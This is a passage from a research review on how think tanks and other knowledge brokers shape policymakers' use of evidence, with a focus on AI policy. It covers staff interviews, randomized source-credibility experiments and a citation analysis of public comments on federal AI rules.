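Think tanks ranked ninth of ten. A Republican staffer called them "so opinionated" and said that even the fairly bipartisan ones had an agenda, since otherwise nobody would fund them. Yet Kirshenbaum also reports that staff frequently called on think tanks they trusted. Staff may distrust think tanks in general but make exceptions for analysts they know. Trust and relationships came up in 25 of the 26 interviews. The longest-serving staff relied on people, including lobbyists, and one Democrat said good lobbyists were worth their weight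 in gold. Staff with less than three years in the job were more likely to search the web or use government resources.

Staff mentioned party just as often. Those from both parties said they usually began by finding out what their leadership thought. One Democratic staffer described looking for science and experts to support the party's talking points, some of which "weren't accurate".

Kirshenbaum had interviewed 30 people by the time of *“R&D” Means Something Different on Capitol Hill*, a 2025 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*. None would call a scientist first to learn about a scientific issue. The scientists who had influenced them most were not always famous, but had kept in touch over time and talked to both parties. Staff in both parties complained that scientists mostly visit Democrats.

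How Kirshenbaum recruited the interviewees may have affected their answers. Congressional staff rarely agree to interviews, and many of the 26 said they would not have done it for anyone else. Kirshenbaum reached them through former colleagues and friends of friends, so the sample consists of people who respond to personal contacts and would be expected to value them. The finding probably doesn't depend wholly on how they were recruited, though, because a 2018 study of staff who worked on water policy, which Kirshenbaum summarizes, came to much the same conclusion. In that study, Petty and colleagues found that the largest theme in staff's answers, at about half, was building a network of people they trusted.

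In a 2016 survey cited in *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (Kornberg and Kinsella, 2023), 81 percent of senior congressional staff called access to high-quality, nonpartisan expertise "very important", but only 24 percent were very satisfied with what they had.

For *Science communication in Congress* (2023), Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues interviewed 58 congressional staff who handled energy, natural resources and science, and surveyed 68 scientists and engineers who had spent a year in Congress as fellows. They distinguished strategic use of science, which means supporting a position the office already holds, from substantive use, which means working out what the position should be. According to *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool*, a summary by the animal-advocacy research group Faunalytics, staff used science strategically 73 percent of the time and substantively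 19 percent. Research on congressional committees in the 1980s had put substantive use at about 17 percent.

The fellows' figures were 68 and 18 percent. In *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking*, Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues (2024) explain that they had expected people with scientific training to do more to shape new positions. The fellows did find science easier to get and to understand, but they worked in offices that had already settled their positions, and more than half said that other considerations had outweighed the science. Think tanks that second researchers to government should probably expect something similar, because a seconded expert can improve what an office knows without changing how it decides.

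Civil servants also need evidence to back up their advice to ministers. A Mowat Centre interviewee told MacKillop and Downe that the center's work could serve as "ammunition" for public servants. Using evidence to support a position already chosen isn't always a misuse. An office that chose its position for good reasons still needs to know whether the facts support it, and its opponents will check whether they do.

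Brokers may have more influence on an office that has not yet taken a position. In Akerlof's figures, 94 percent of staff in that situation said they lacked time, compared with 67 percent of staff defending an established position. They also had more trouble finding information and knowing whom to ask. Energy and the environment are among the most polarized subjects in Congress, so a larger share of questions may well be open on AI. CSET reported that the automation of AI research was largely missing from policy conversations in 2025, which suggests that many offices had no position on it. A former Senate committee staffer, replying to Kirshenbaum in *Helping Scientists and Engineers Work With Congress* in Issues in Science and Technology, urged scientists to help staff understand what is known and unknown about issues including AI, and distinguished this from lobbying for research money.

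### Two Chinese brokers of AI policy

Hardly any of this research concerns AI, and even less concerns AI risk. One exception is *Navigating the In‐Between Space* (Zhang, 2025), a study of two prominent Chinese think tanks, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University. Zhang treats officials, companies and academics as separate "communities of practice", groups whose members learn from each other by doing the same kind of work. A think tank at the edge of several groups can carry ideas between them. Zhang concludes that both think tanks influence AI governance in this way, and sometimes connect Chinese groups with foreign ones. Their approaches differ somewhat because they are different kinds of organization with different ties to the government.

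CAICT has very close ties to the Chinese government. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, by the American think tank IAPS, describes it as a think tank within China's industry ministry. According to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, that ministry co-signs China's AI regulations and does much of the technical work behind them, much of it through CAICT and similar bodies, which also set standards and run tests. This gives CAICT the access to rule-drafting officials that American think tanks spend years seeking. It barely fits the usual definition of a think tank, which places think tanks outside government.

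CISS does more of its brokering abroad. Since October 2019, CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security. These are "Track 2" talks, in which Chinese and American experts meet without formally representing their governments. The Americans must value the talks partly because people at CISS can pass on what they hear to Chinese officials. Researchers at a Chinese institute without such connections might speak more freely but be less useful to the Americans.

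*Whispering advice, roaring praises*, by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, finds that room for truly independent think tanks there "has become negligible". The Chinese cases therefore can't show whether a broker can be both close to officials and independent. They do suggest that a broker can carry knowledge between groups without much independence. It is harder to tell whether such a broker can also bring officials news they don't want to hear, which is the question that matters for AI risk.

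### Measuring success

Most brokers cannot say exactly what they have changed. When MacKillop and Downe asked for examples of impact, interviewees often described helping officials understand a messy problem or changing how they talked about evidence. Such effects may be real and important, but they are hard to document, and often only the broker can report them. All 12 leaders in Martin's study believed that leadership helps determine whether organizations like theirs succeed, though leaders could be expected to say so. Martin acknowledges that the study relies on their own reports and recommends asking the officials and academics who work with them.

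Literature reviews collect more cases but have the same weakness. In a global review of research on environmental management, Nguyen and Cvitanovic (2025) examined 56 case studies of what helps scientists and policymakers exchange knowledge. A list of what helped can't show how often the same factors were present when brokers failed. Many failed brokers may also have had good relationships and arrived on time. Martin cites a 2022 review by Oliver and colleagues, who found that most studies of efforts to connect research and policy were descriptions of single cases by the people involved.

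A few researchers have tried to measure effects directly. Research to Action's *Using intermediaries* (2017) describes a project that mapped the connections one broker made between scientists and decision-makers in the first 12 months of the job, and surveyed scientists at the same organization. A map of contacts is better evidence than a broker's memory, but it shows only who met whom, and the meetings may not have changed any decision. Randomized trials can isolate the effect of one factor, such as the name on a report, but they cannot reproduce a relationship that took years to build.

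Bortolus, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Brokers at the Science-Policy interface*, studied biosecurity and environmental management, the field closest to AI risk in that it deals with rare events that can do great harm. The team of 14 held workshops and debates with researchers and policymakers during 2023 and drew on their own experience. They identified seven kinds of broker, from scientific academies to Indigenous organizations, and grouped think tanks with charities and foundations. They also listed 20 incentives that bring researchers, brokers and policymakers together. Policymakers want someone to translate the research, while brokers always want influence and financial gain.

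Martin's interviewees described brokers more favorably, as people driven by social justice and a belief in evidence. Neither team watched brokers at work, so the difference may come from whom they asked. Bortolus and colleagues also say that sponsors strongly influence think tanks' agendas. They want brokers to publish how they choose their evidence and how policymakers chose them, but concede that nobody yet knows which kinds of oversight would help and which would do damage.

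### What is left when a model can write the brief

Almost all the interviews with congressional staff took place before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A staffer can now get a summary of PFAS research from a language model in seconds, which raises the question of what staff still need think tanks for.

R Street, a Washington think tank that favors free markets, put that question to an international conference of think tanks in Morocco. R Street's *The Knowledge in This Room* concludes that a model can strengthen the evidence but cannot replace the people a decision affects, who have to judge what the evidence means locally and which outcomes they could accept. They work that out by meeting, so a model cannot look it up beforehand. R Street therefore sees its future in convening people who disagree. It has an interest in that conclusion, since it already runs several such coalitions. Still,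 CSET's closed workshop on the automation of AI research is a fair example, because no model could have reported where the experts agreed before they had worked it out themselves.

In China, Xu, He and Chen (2025), in *Knowledge Integration, Talent Aggregation, and Brand Communication*, argue that language models are changing how people process information and advise decision-makers, and that think tanks must change too. Bortolus and colleagues go furthest, suggesting that AI could replace every kind of broker in finding, summarizing and translating evidence, perhaps within a few years. They worry that a model may favor information that fits its user's history and interests. Such a model would make it easier for an office to find support for a position it already holds.

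The interviews suggest that new staff would be the first to use a model instead of waiting for a think tank's brief, because they have few contacts and already rely on web searches. Experienced staff have people to call. One of Kirshenbaum's interviewees spent whole days hearing about crises, 95 percent of which were not real, and staff will hear more such claims as fluent briefs become easier to produce. That could make a trusted acquaintance more valuable, or it could lead staff to have a model sort the real crises from the false ones.

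Brokers told the Cardiff researchers that speed was very important, but it will count for less when everyone has it. Access to unpublished evidence, such as what AI developers know about their own systems, should count for more. A recognized name may also count for more, because an office looking for evidence to support its position needs a source it can cite, and a senator can quote a Georgetown research center at a hearing more easily than a chatbot.

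## Experiments on which sources officials believe

A senator can quote a Georgetown research center more easily than a chatbot, but that doesn't show that anyone would judge the same words differently without Georgetown's name on them. An official who trusts RAND's reports more than those of CNAS may be responding to the name, or to differences in subject, method or readership. To isolate the effect of the name, experimenters put different names on the same text and choose at random who receives which version. The groups of readers then differ only by chance, so a consistent gap between their judgments, called the source effect, has to come from the name.

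Interviews are a poor way to measure which sources officials believe. The congressional staff who spoke to Kirshenbaum ranked think tanks near the bottom of their sources, yet often phoned the think tanks they trusted. What officials say about a source can differ from how they use its work, as some of the experiments found.

### Switching the name on a study

Doberstein (2017), in *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?*, ran an experiment with policy analysts in the government of British Columbia. They read short summaries of research by universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. The research covered the minimum wage and income splitting, a tax rule that lets a couple shift income from the higher earner to the lower one. The analysts rated each summary on a four-step scale from "not credible at all" to "very credible". Half saw the real authors' names. For the other half, Doberstein reassigned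 the names at random and left the text unchanged.

One of the minimum wage studies came from the Fraser Institute, a prolific think tank on the Canadian right. Under its own name, it received the lowest average rating of any study on that subject. Other analysts read the same words as the work of University of Toronto academics. Their odds of choosing a higher credibility category were nearly 300 percent greater, Doberstein writes in Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*

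The 300 percent rise is in the odds that an analyst calls the study credible, so the share of analysts who do so grows less than fourfold. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. If 20 percent of analysts would have called the study credible under the Fraser name, the odds are 20 to 80, or one to four. A rise of 300 percent multiplies the odds by four, which makes them one to one, so 50 percent would now call it credible. If the starting point were 50 percent, the same rise would take it to 80.

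Attributing a study to a left-leaning organization could similarly lower its credibility. Analysts gave very high ratings to a minimum wage study by Toronto economists. When it seemed to come from the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives (CCPA), a left-of-center think tank, the odds of a higher rating fell by 68 percent. For example, if 80 percent of analysts would have called the study credible under its real authors' names, about 56 percent would have done so under the CCPA's.

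Doberstein singled out these two cases, and he calls the differences only "at times extraordinarily large", so the typical effect was presumably smaller. On average, academic research came first, think tanks second and research-based advocacy groups last. Doberstein then repeated the experiment with analysts in Ontario, Saskatchewan and Newfoundland. *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017) reports the same pattern there, with an especially large penalty for sources that analysts saw as ideological. His conference abstract, *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (2016), gives a total of 701 analysts in four provincial governments.

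In UBC Okanagan News' *Do think-tanks matter?* (2016), Doberstein says that many analysts seem to be taking shortcuts and giving academics a free pass. Some discounting of think-tank studies is still sensible, because an analyst who reads a summary can't see the data or any results that were left out. If an institute reaches the same conclusion about the minimum wage every time, a reader can predict the result of its latest study and learns little from it. Doberstein partly agrees. He thinks that analysts are prudent to sort studies by source, but that they perhaps do so to the point where they stop weighing the evidence. He also points out that academics have biases of their own and sometimes leave null results unpublished.

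The effect would probably be smaller on an ordinary working day, because each analyst rated the credibility of several studies in one sitting with the names in view. That setup encourages people to compare the names.

The main AI policy organizations are also hard to place in Doberstein's categories. CSET is a think tank that carries a university's name. RAND looks more like one of the "handful of think tanks with no obvious ideological bent" that he exempts from his criticism of predictable conclusions. The experiment shows how readers judge a study when they think they know its politics, and an official reading a CSET brief on chip supply chains may or may not think that.

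### A field trial in Spanish town halls

The Canadian analysts only had to give an opinion, but *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption* (García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) examined what officials in Spain did. The researchers needed a policy that was cheap, effective, easy to observe and neither left-wing nor right-wing, and they chose improving towns' Wikipedia pages. In an earlier randomized trial by other researchers, improving the pages of Spanish towns, for example by adding photographs and notes on local festivals, had raised overnight stays by 9 percent. Few officials were likely to have heard of that result.

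The team took 5,678 municipalities with some tourism and divided them at random into six groups of about 950. Five groups received the advice by email:

- a policy brief from a think tank on the mayor's side of politics
- the same brief from a think tank on the opposite side
- the same brief from a professor at the London School of Economics (LSE), a name with little political meaning in a Spanish town hall
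- an article in a newspaper on the mayor's side
- the same article in a newspaper on the opposite side

The researchers did not contact the sixth group. The think tanks, FAES on the right and Fundación Alternativas on the left, were real and well known. The professor was one of the researchers. Every email came from the same small tourism institute, so officials had to open the message to learn whose advice it was. Reminders followed for seven months, and callers phoned the town halls to say that an email was waiting.

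The researchers then looked for edits of the recommended kind on each town's Spanish Wikipedia page between late May and the end of December 2022. Two people who didn't know which group a town was in judged whether each edit counted, and a third settled disagreements. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, so some edits had nothing to do with the town hall, and the towns that were not contacted show how many such edits to expect.

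| Who sent the advice | Towns with a recommended edit | Gain over no message |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.6% | |
| Think tank, mayor's side | 4.2% | 1.7 points |
| Newspaper, mayor's side | 4.2% | 1.7 points |
| LSE professor | 3.5% | 0.9 points |
| Newspaper, opposite side | 3.0% | 0.4 points |
| Think tank, opposite side | 2.7% | 0.2 points |

Advice from the mayor's own side raised adoption of a free and proven way to attract tourists by more than 65 percent (p = 0.03), from about 24 towns to 40 in a group of 950. More than 95 percent of the towns still did not adopt it. The researchers had asked 84 academics to predict the results. The academics ranked the senders correctly but expected 34 percent of towns to act on advice from their own side, about eight times the real figure.

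Advice from the opposite political side produced no detectable gain. In *Informer ideology matters*, García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues tell general readers that such advice "has no effect", but the data are also compatible with a gain of about 1.6 points. When the team compared the two kinds of political sender directly, advice from the mayor's own side did better (p = 0.02), which is reasonable evidence that the sender's politics mattered.

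The LSE result is the hardest to interpret. The professor's gain was a little over half that of an allied think tank, and it was not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.27) or from the ally's gain (p = 0.34). A neutral institution might therefore be as persuasive as an ally or not persuasive at all. Before the trial, the team estimated that groups of this size would reliably reveal only differences of 2 to 2.6 points. They think the true threshold was lower, but all the measured gains were below 2. When effects are this close to the limit of what a trial can detect, significant results tend to be overestimates, so the 65 percent figure may be too high.

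The *American Economic Review* published the trial in July 2026, and Garcia-Hombrados and colleagues (2026) give the same 65 percent in the final abstract.

### Believing advice and acting on it

In the Spanish data, recipients clicked through to the brief, the article or the editing instructions on about 6 percent of the emails, and this rate hardly varied with the sender. There is therefore no sign that officials refused to read the other side's advice. The sender's politics seems to have mattered after people had the information.

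In the spring of 2023, García-Hombrados and colleagues invited 17,044 local officials to take an online survey, and 1,600 completed it. The survey included an experiment on road signs that display the number of traffic deaths. Most officials expected the signs to help or to do nothing. The researchers then summarized a study in *Science* that found the signs increase crashes nearby. A third of the towns got this summary from a think tank on their side, a third from one on the opposite side and a third from the LSE. The analysis covers 951 of the officials.

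When the opposing think tank presented the study, 50 percent of the officials believed it, compared with about 68 percent for the allied think tank and 70 percent for the LSE, the neutral institution. The share who said they would follow the study's recommendation was 34 percent for the opposing think tank, 43 percent for the ally and 48 percent for the LSE. On both questions, the difference between the ally and the LSE could easily be chance, but both clearly did better than the opposing think tank.

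It is disturbing that officials' belief in a study from one of the world's leading journals could fall by almost twenty points because of who forwarded it. Each official saw only one name, so the survey avoids the Canadian problem of showing names side by side.

The neutral name therefore looked better in the survey than in the field. The researchers suggest that mayors need more than belief in advice to act on it, and that an ally provides whatever else is needed. They tested whether this was party loyalty. A think tank with ties to the mayor's own party had no more influence than an allied think tank generally, so mayors probably weren't acting to please their party. It is unknown what else an ally provides. The difference between the LSE and the ally in the field may also have been due to chance.

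### Legislators and their staff

Congressional staff are closer to the people who will decide on AI policy. *More than Mere Access* (Furnas, LaPira and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 436 of them read about an invented person or group making a request. The experiment varied who was asking, what they wanted and what evidence they offered. Staff were no more likely to meet a donor or a lobbyist than a constituent. But they were more likely to use information, and to recommend the position it supported, if it came from a think tank that shared their ideology. This effect was especially large among strong partisans and people at the ideological extremes.

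Staff also thought that information from a think tank on their side reflected what constituents wanted, even though think tanks are unelected. This belief helps explain the result, because an office needs to know whether a position is politically safe as well as whether the facts support it, and a familiar ally seems to reassure staff on both. The abstract gives no effect sizes, and the answers date from 2017, according to Furnas's replication data. Staff were saying what they would do about a hypothetical request, but their answers fit with both parties' habit of citing think tanks on their own side.

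*Limits of Lobbying* describes four field experiments in two American states between 2016 and 2018, in which real lobbyists gave state legislators policy expertise. The researchers found no evidence that this changed the positions legislators took in public. Those positions did change when a nonpartisan member of the legislature's staff provided the same expertise. Legislators seem to have been cautious about the lobbyists' expertise because the lobbyists had an interest in the outcome.

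*Unreliable yet influential?*, Cruz's study of Chilean politicians, goes against most of this. In 2022, Cruz surveyed about 300 mayors, councilors, members of Congress and others, who first rated the credibility of six sources on a seven-point scale. Cruz worried that they would shade their answers because they thought they were supposed to be wary of private interests, so Cruz asked how a politician like themselves would rate each source. An academic from a leading university scored 5.9, a government environmental agency 5.2, the environmental group Oceana 4.4 and the association of private banks 3.6. Left-wing politicians rated the bank workers' union higher than right-wing politicians did, and the association of private banks lower.

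The politicians then read about three proposed policies, each with benefits and costs, and rated them from 1 to 10. Only the named source of the criticism varied. Criticism from a trusted source mostly didn't lower ratings more than the same criticism from a less trusted one. A plan for denser housing scored 5.5 when an academic criticized it and 5.4 when a housing association did. Politicians distrusted interest groups but gave their arguments the same weight as anyone else's. Ideology made no reliable difference either.

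This survey is the best evidence that a source's effect on stated trust may not carry over to decisions, but it has two weaknesses. First, everyone read some criticism, so there is no way to measure how much the criticism moved the ratings. If it moved them very little, there was little effect for the critic's name to strengthen or weaken. Second, with about 300 people, the survey could miss modest effects. A plan to expand nuclear power scored 3.8 when the government agency criticized it and 4.3 when Oceana did. One would expect a gap in that direction if the more trusted source were more persuasive, but it was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.1). Cruz also allows that the cues may have been too brief to shift existing opinions.

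### How the public reacts

Officials answer to voters, so it matters a little whether the public trusts the same sources they do. In February and March 2025, researchers in Finland surveyed 2,546 citizens using two invented scenarios, one of which described a report on inflation, climate change or immigration published by university researchers, the government or a think tank. Compared with a government report, people rated a university report about 8 points more accurate on a scale from 0 to 100, and they rated a think tank report's accuracy no differently to a significant degree. But their support for changing government policy because of the report was 7.5 points lower when it came from a think tank.

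The Finns thought a think tank's facts were about as good as the government's but still didn't want to act on them. One possible reason is that many Finnish think tanks have open ties to political parties, and people may suspect them of deciding on a recommendation before looking at the facts.

The other scenario, a proposal to ban demonstrations, was unpopular whoever made it, with an average acceptability of 23 out of 100. Attributing it to a university added 4.5 points, and attributing it to a think tank added nothing. The source has less influence on people who already have a strong view. The university's advantage on accuracy was also smaller for climate change and immigration, which divide Finns, than for inflation.

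### Why the experiments disagree

Naming a neutral or academic source helps in British Columbia, in Finland and in the Spanish survey, while naming an ally helps in Congress and in the Spanish field trial. In Chile, the named source hardly matters. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since several of these results are close to the limit of what the samples could detect, but the experiments also differ in design.

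One possible reason the results differ is that the researchers studied different kinds of officials. Provincial analysts in Canada are career public servants who advise whichever party wins, so a study that looks partisan is awkward for them to show a minister. A congressional aide works for one politician, and mayors and councilors are politicians themselves. Akerlof's interviews suggest that congressional staff mostly look for science to support a position their office already holds, and an allied think tank's brief is ideal for that.

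The studies also measured different things. Canadian analysts rated the credibility of sources, and academics get the highest credibility ratings almost everywhere, including in Chile. The Spanish field trial measured an action, and the Chilean experiment measured an opinion about a policy. A neutral source's name seems to help less as studies move from measuring trust to measuring action. The evidence for this is thin, though, and the American states provide a counterexample, since neutral legislative staffers there did change what legislators did.

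Doberstein's headline comparison also doesn't sort analysts by their politics, so the think tank penalty averages the reactions of those who agree with the Fraser Institute and those who strongly dislike it. In the Spanish field trial, the allied think tank gained 1.7 points and the opposing one 0.2. The average is about 0.9, which matches the gain for the LSE, the neutral university. A partisan think tank that wrote to equal numbers of allies and opponents would therefore have changed about as many pages as the LSE did, but nearly all of them would have been on its own side.

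This matters for think tanks because they can't put a different name on each copy of a report. An organization that wants to help one party write a bill may do better with a clear political identity, though this makes it useless to the other party. An organization that wants the whole committee to accept a fact does better if nobody can guess its politics. The Spanish survey suggests that a neutral name has an advantage with a mixed audience, since 70 percent of officials were convinced under the neutral name, compared with an average of about 59 percent for the two think tanks. García-Hombrados and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between effectiveness and outreach.

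### When officials can't judge the evidence

A source effect is easier to understand if officials pay little attention to signs of a study's quality. In November 2025, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos surveyed 1,713 local officials across the United States for *What policymakers want* (2026). They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of invented options with randomly chosen features, and researchers infer from the choices which features matter. The options were programs to reduce evictions, youth crime or employee burnout. Each table listed 15 features, such as cost, sample size, effect size and whether the city council liked the program.

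The experiment's 15 features didn't include the research's author, so it can't show a source effect, but it does show how much some other features influenced officials. They were 28 points more likely to recommend a program with a large effect than one with no effect. Whether the evidence came from a randomized experiment or a focus group made about 2 points' difference, which could be chance. Officials also saw research as more rigorous when it found a large effect. Only 0.7 percent of those invited answered the survey, and respondents were mostly Democrats and mostly staff rather than elected officials.

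If officials largely ignore a table entry saying that a study was a randomized experiment, a think tank's careful methods won't persuade them directly. Those methods can still matter if the think tank's reputation depends on them, because officials can then rely on the reputation instead of checking the methods themselves. But a think tank can keep its reputation after its methods get worse, and officials who don't check the methods are unlikely to notice.

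In real documents, the effect of a source's name is hard to separate from the effect of the evidence's quality. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases* describes an experiment in which strong evidence raised policymakers' support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale. The strong evidence on cash payments to the poor came from scholarly reviews and the weak evidence from a local news story, so part of the rise may have come from the word "scholars" rather than the quality of the evidence. Doberstein's method of switching labels avoids this problem.

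### Applying the results to AI risk

None of these experiments used a text about AI or tested the names of RAND, CSET, CNAS or an AI company. The closest in subject is probably the Chilean question about nuclear power, where the name made no clear difference.

The policies in the experiments were mostly small and familiar. Editing a Wikipedia page is free and easy to undo. Requiring AI developers to guard their model weights would cost money and create opposition, and nobody could prove that it had prevented a theft. García-Hombrados and colleagues expect the sender's politics to matter more when people also disagree about the evidence, as they do about climate change. If they are right, the effect for AI risk would be at least as large as the one they measured. The Finnish scenarios suggest instead that people with settled views may stop listening to any messenger. AI risk may fall in between,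 since many officials have heard the arguments but fewer have settled views.

It is also unclear who counts as an ally on AI risk. The Spanish team could sort think tanks and mayors into left and right, but views on AI risk don't follow party lines so neatly. Two officials from the same party may disagree about whether competition with China or a loss of control over AI is the greater danger, and prefer different think tanks as a result. Many officials may not know where an AI think tank stands. Cruz included a made-up housing association among the Chilean sources, and politicians on average trusted it almost as much as the government agency, so officials may be willing to trust an organization they don't recognize. But politicians on the left rated the invented association a full point higher than those on the right did, based only on its name, "Association for Affordable Housing". An organization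 with "AI safety" in its name could unintentionally send a similar signal.

Most of the officials in these studies were local or provincial. The exception is the 436 congressional staff, who were surveyed in 2017. No experiment here covers the White House or the Commerce Department, where much of American AI policy is developed.

The experiments also depend on brief contact, usually one reading of one text. The Spanish trial involved the longest contact, with months of reminders, but the LSE professor was still a stranger to the mayors. Brokers say that their influence comes from years of answering calls. Maureen Dobbins and colleagues came closer to testing that in a randomized trial in Canada, published in 2009. They divided 108 public health departments into three groups. The first could use an online registry of research, the second also received research messages tailored to its work,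 and the third had both of these and the help of a knowledge broker. Only the second group showed a clear improvement, in its programs for healthy weight in children. The groups received different services, so this isn't a source effect. It is a reason not to assume that a longer relationship must work better than a good email, though the trial was much shorter than the relationships brokers describe.

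An experiment on AI risk would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could send congressional offices the same brief on the theft of model weights, attributed to RAND, CSET, CNAS, an AI developer or an unknown institute, and record which offices asked for a follow-up meeting. The organizations would have to lend their names, as FAES and Fundación Alternativas did in Spain, and a think tank that expected the fewest requests would have little reason to agree.

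## What citation counts show

Committee reports, hearing transcripts and letters to federal agencies are public, and many list their sources. Researchers can therefore trace which evidence people put in front of officials and who supplied it. They don't need anyone's cooperation, whereas a think tank can refuse to lend its name to an experiment. They can also cover thousands of documents, while interviewers reach a few dozen people.

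### Comments on AI rules

Comments to a federal agency go into a docket, the public file it opens for each planned rule or request for information. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, gathered 40 dockets on AI from ten agencies. They kept only dockets that had led to some response, such as guidance or a report, because a response suggested that the agency had taken the comments seriously. The dockets contained 13,698 comments. The team dropped those shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, along with mass-mailed duplicates and files without usable text, which left 2,664.

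The researchers marked the citations in 101 comments by hand, then had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, extract the citations from all the comments. In the hand-marked comments, about 82 percent of the citing sentences the model returned were correct, and it found about 90 percent of those the researchers had marked. For footnotes and reference lists, both figures were about 81 percent. These errors would distort the comparison between commenters only if the model missed more citations in one group's letters than in another's. The researchers then sorted 26,540 cited sources into four kinds. More than half were websites, a fifth were research articles, and the rest were government documents and legal sources.

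Long comments contain more citations, so a raw count would partly measure who writes at length. Tran and colleagues therefore used a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed. It predicts the number of citations in a comment from its length and the type of commenter, and accounts for organizations that cite heavily in everything they write and for dockets that invite more evidence than others. Doubling a comment's length multiplies its expected citations by about 2.4.

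The model compares every other type of commenter with business, the largest group. A business comment of average length has about 4 citations (4.01). The ratio for civil society organizations is 2.32, so a civil society comment of the same length should have about 9 (4.01 × 2.32). The same multiplication gives the other figures in the middle column.

| Commenter | Citations in a comment of average length | Research articles cited, relative to business |
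|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 times |
| Business | 4.0 | 1 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | 1.1 times |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 5.6 times |
| Civil society organizations | 9.3 | 3.4 times |
| Universities | 9.6 | 8.2 times |

The differences among the last four groups in the middle column could be due to chance, but the gap between each of them and business is too large to be chance. Businesses mostly cite websites, citing about one research article for every six websites. Trade associations cite legal sources more than three times as often as the companies they tend to represent do. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies describe their experience while their associations argue the law.

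Some scholars have feared that companies would capture agencies by overwhelming them with technical material. Tran and colleagues found little sign of this in the comments, though they note that companies can also influence policy through lobbying, the press and testimony. Citation counts may also undervalue companies' contributions. An AI developer that describes its own unpublished safety tests has nothing to cite, but its comment may contain the most important evidence in the docket.

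### Where the think tanks are

Tran and colleagues have no category for think tanks. They assigned each organization its federal industry code, which reflects an employer's main activity, and grouped the codes into business, trade associations, civil society, universities and government. A unit of a larger organization takes its parent's code, so CSET, which belongs to Georgetown, would count as a university. CNAS probably falls under civil society. RAND is harder to place, since its main activity is research but it is neither a university nor a campaign group.

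The study therefore can't show whether think tanks supply more or better evidence than other commenters. The civil society figure of about 9 citations presumably averages think tanks with privacy campaigners and professional societies, and the university figure mixes policy centers with computer science departments. The coding was also imperfect. A language model picked the right code for 84 of 100 test organizations, although the team kept only the answers the model rated as high-confidence and coded some of the rest by hand. Adding a think tank category and rerunning the analysis would take fairly little work, and the result would be more useful to anyone choosing among brokers than the comparison with business.

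### Commenters who cite themselves

At least half of the organizations in the study cited their own work, meaning a page on their website or a paper by one of their people. Tran and colleagues had expected this mainly from companies, based on earlier research on the food industry. About half of business comments contained a self-citation, but the differences between types of commenter were too small to be reliable.

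The differences between individual organizations were much larger. Of 779 commenters, 38 made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations (54.8 percent), an average of 55 each. The other 400 or so that cited themselves averaged about four. Some of the 38 probably comment on almost every AI docket, which would raise their totals. The 38 were 13 civil society organizations, 10 companies, 9 universities and 6 trade associations.

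Brokers with research teams can be expected to cite themselves. CSET, for example, has good reason to use its data on the AI workforce in a comment on high-skilled immigration. But a footnote makes a claim look as if someone else supports it, and an official in a hurry may not notice that the commenter wrote the source. Companies' self-citations were also less checked by outsiders than universities' were. When business commenters cited their own research papers, 64 percent were preprints, which are posted online before peer review, compared with 38.5 percent for universities.

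### Preprints

Preprints made up 41.9 percent of the research citations in the comments (1,867 of 4,451). Trade associations used them least and civil society organizations most, but the differences between groups were not reliable once the team accounted for the habits of individual organizations. Peer-reviewed journals or conferences later published 401 of the 921 different preprints. Some of the others were too recent to have gone through review.

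Tran and colleagues say their figure nearly matches one from a 2025 study by Suh and Byrne, whom they credit with finding that preprint citations in AI policy documents rose from 5 percent in 2015 to 40 percent in 2024. The two figures measure different things. *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (Suh, Bang and Han, 2025), an earlier version of that study, covers academic papers, not official documents. Suh, Bang and Han searched Web of Science, a database of scholarly publications, for papers with the keywords "AI" and "policy", then calculated the share that cited at least one preprint from arXiv, the main preprint server in computing. Tran and colleagues instead calculated the share of individual references that were preprints.

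In the United States, the share of papers citing a preprint rose from 3 percent in 2015 to 50 percent in 2023, then fell to 38 percent in 2024. Between 2015 and 2024, the share rose from 5 to 38 percent in Europe and from zero to 42 percent in South Korea. Suh and colleagues link the rise to the pandemic and the release of ChatGPT, but they ran no statistical tests. Their search may also have caught papers unrelated to government, because in machine learning a "policy" is the rule an AI agent uses to choose actions. Their figures are therefore weak evidence about policymaking, although they fit the general impression that people who write about AI no longer wait for peer review.

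For an official, the figure from the comments matters more. If a comment on an AI docket cites ten research papers, about four will typically be papers that no journal or conference had reviewed when the comment arrived. Those papers may still be right, and the reviewed ones may be out of date because the field changes so quickly. But "the research shows" is a weaker guarantee on AI than on most subjects.

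### Honest brokers and issue advocates

Tran and colleagues interpret their results using Pielke's roles. They call civil society commenters honest brokers because these organizations cite every kind of source and so leave a range of options open. They see companies as issue advocates because companies cite little and rely on their own status and experience. In their reading, universities and government bodies come closer to science arbiters, who supply the facts they know best.

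The data do not fully support the labels. Pielke's roles depend on how an expert affects the range of policy options, but Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not record which options a comment endorses. They instead infer whether a comment could broaden the choice from the amount, origin and publication status of its evidence. By these measures, a group that wants to ban police use of facial recognition would look like an honest broker if it cited thirty studies, court cases and news stories, all about wrongful arrests. A small company that set out licensing, audits, liability and doing nothing as options, but included only two footnotes, would look like an advocate.

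Tran and colleagues also did not examine the text around each citation, so a study that a commenter attacks counts the same as one cited in support. They partly anticipate these objections, saying that the roles may belong to particular organizations more than to sectors, and that a comment drawing mainly on its author's own work narrows the evidence whoever the author is. The counts do support the more modest claim that, on AI dockets, civil society organizations give officials more sources to check than companies do.

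### Different parties, different research

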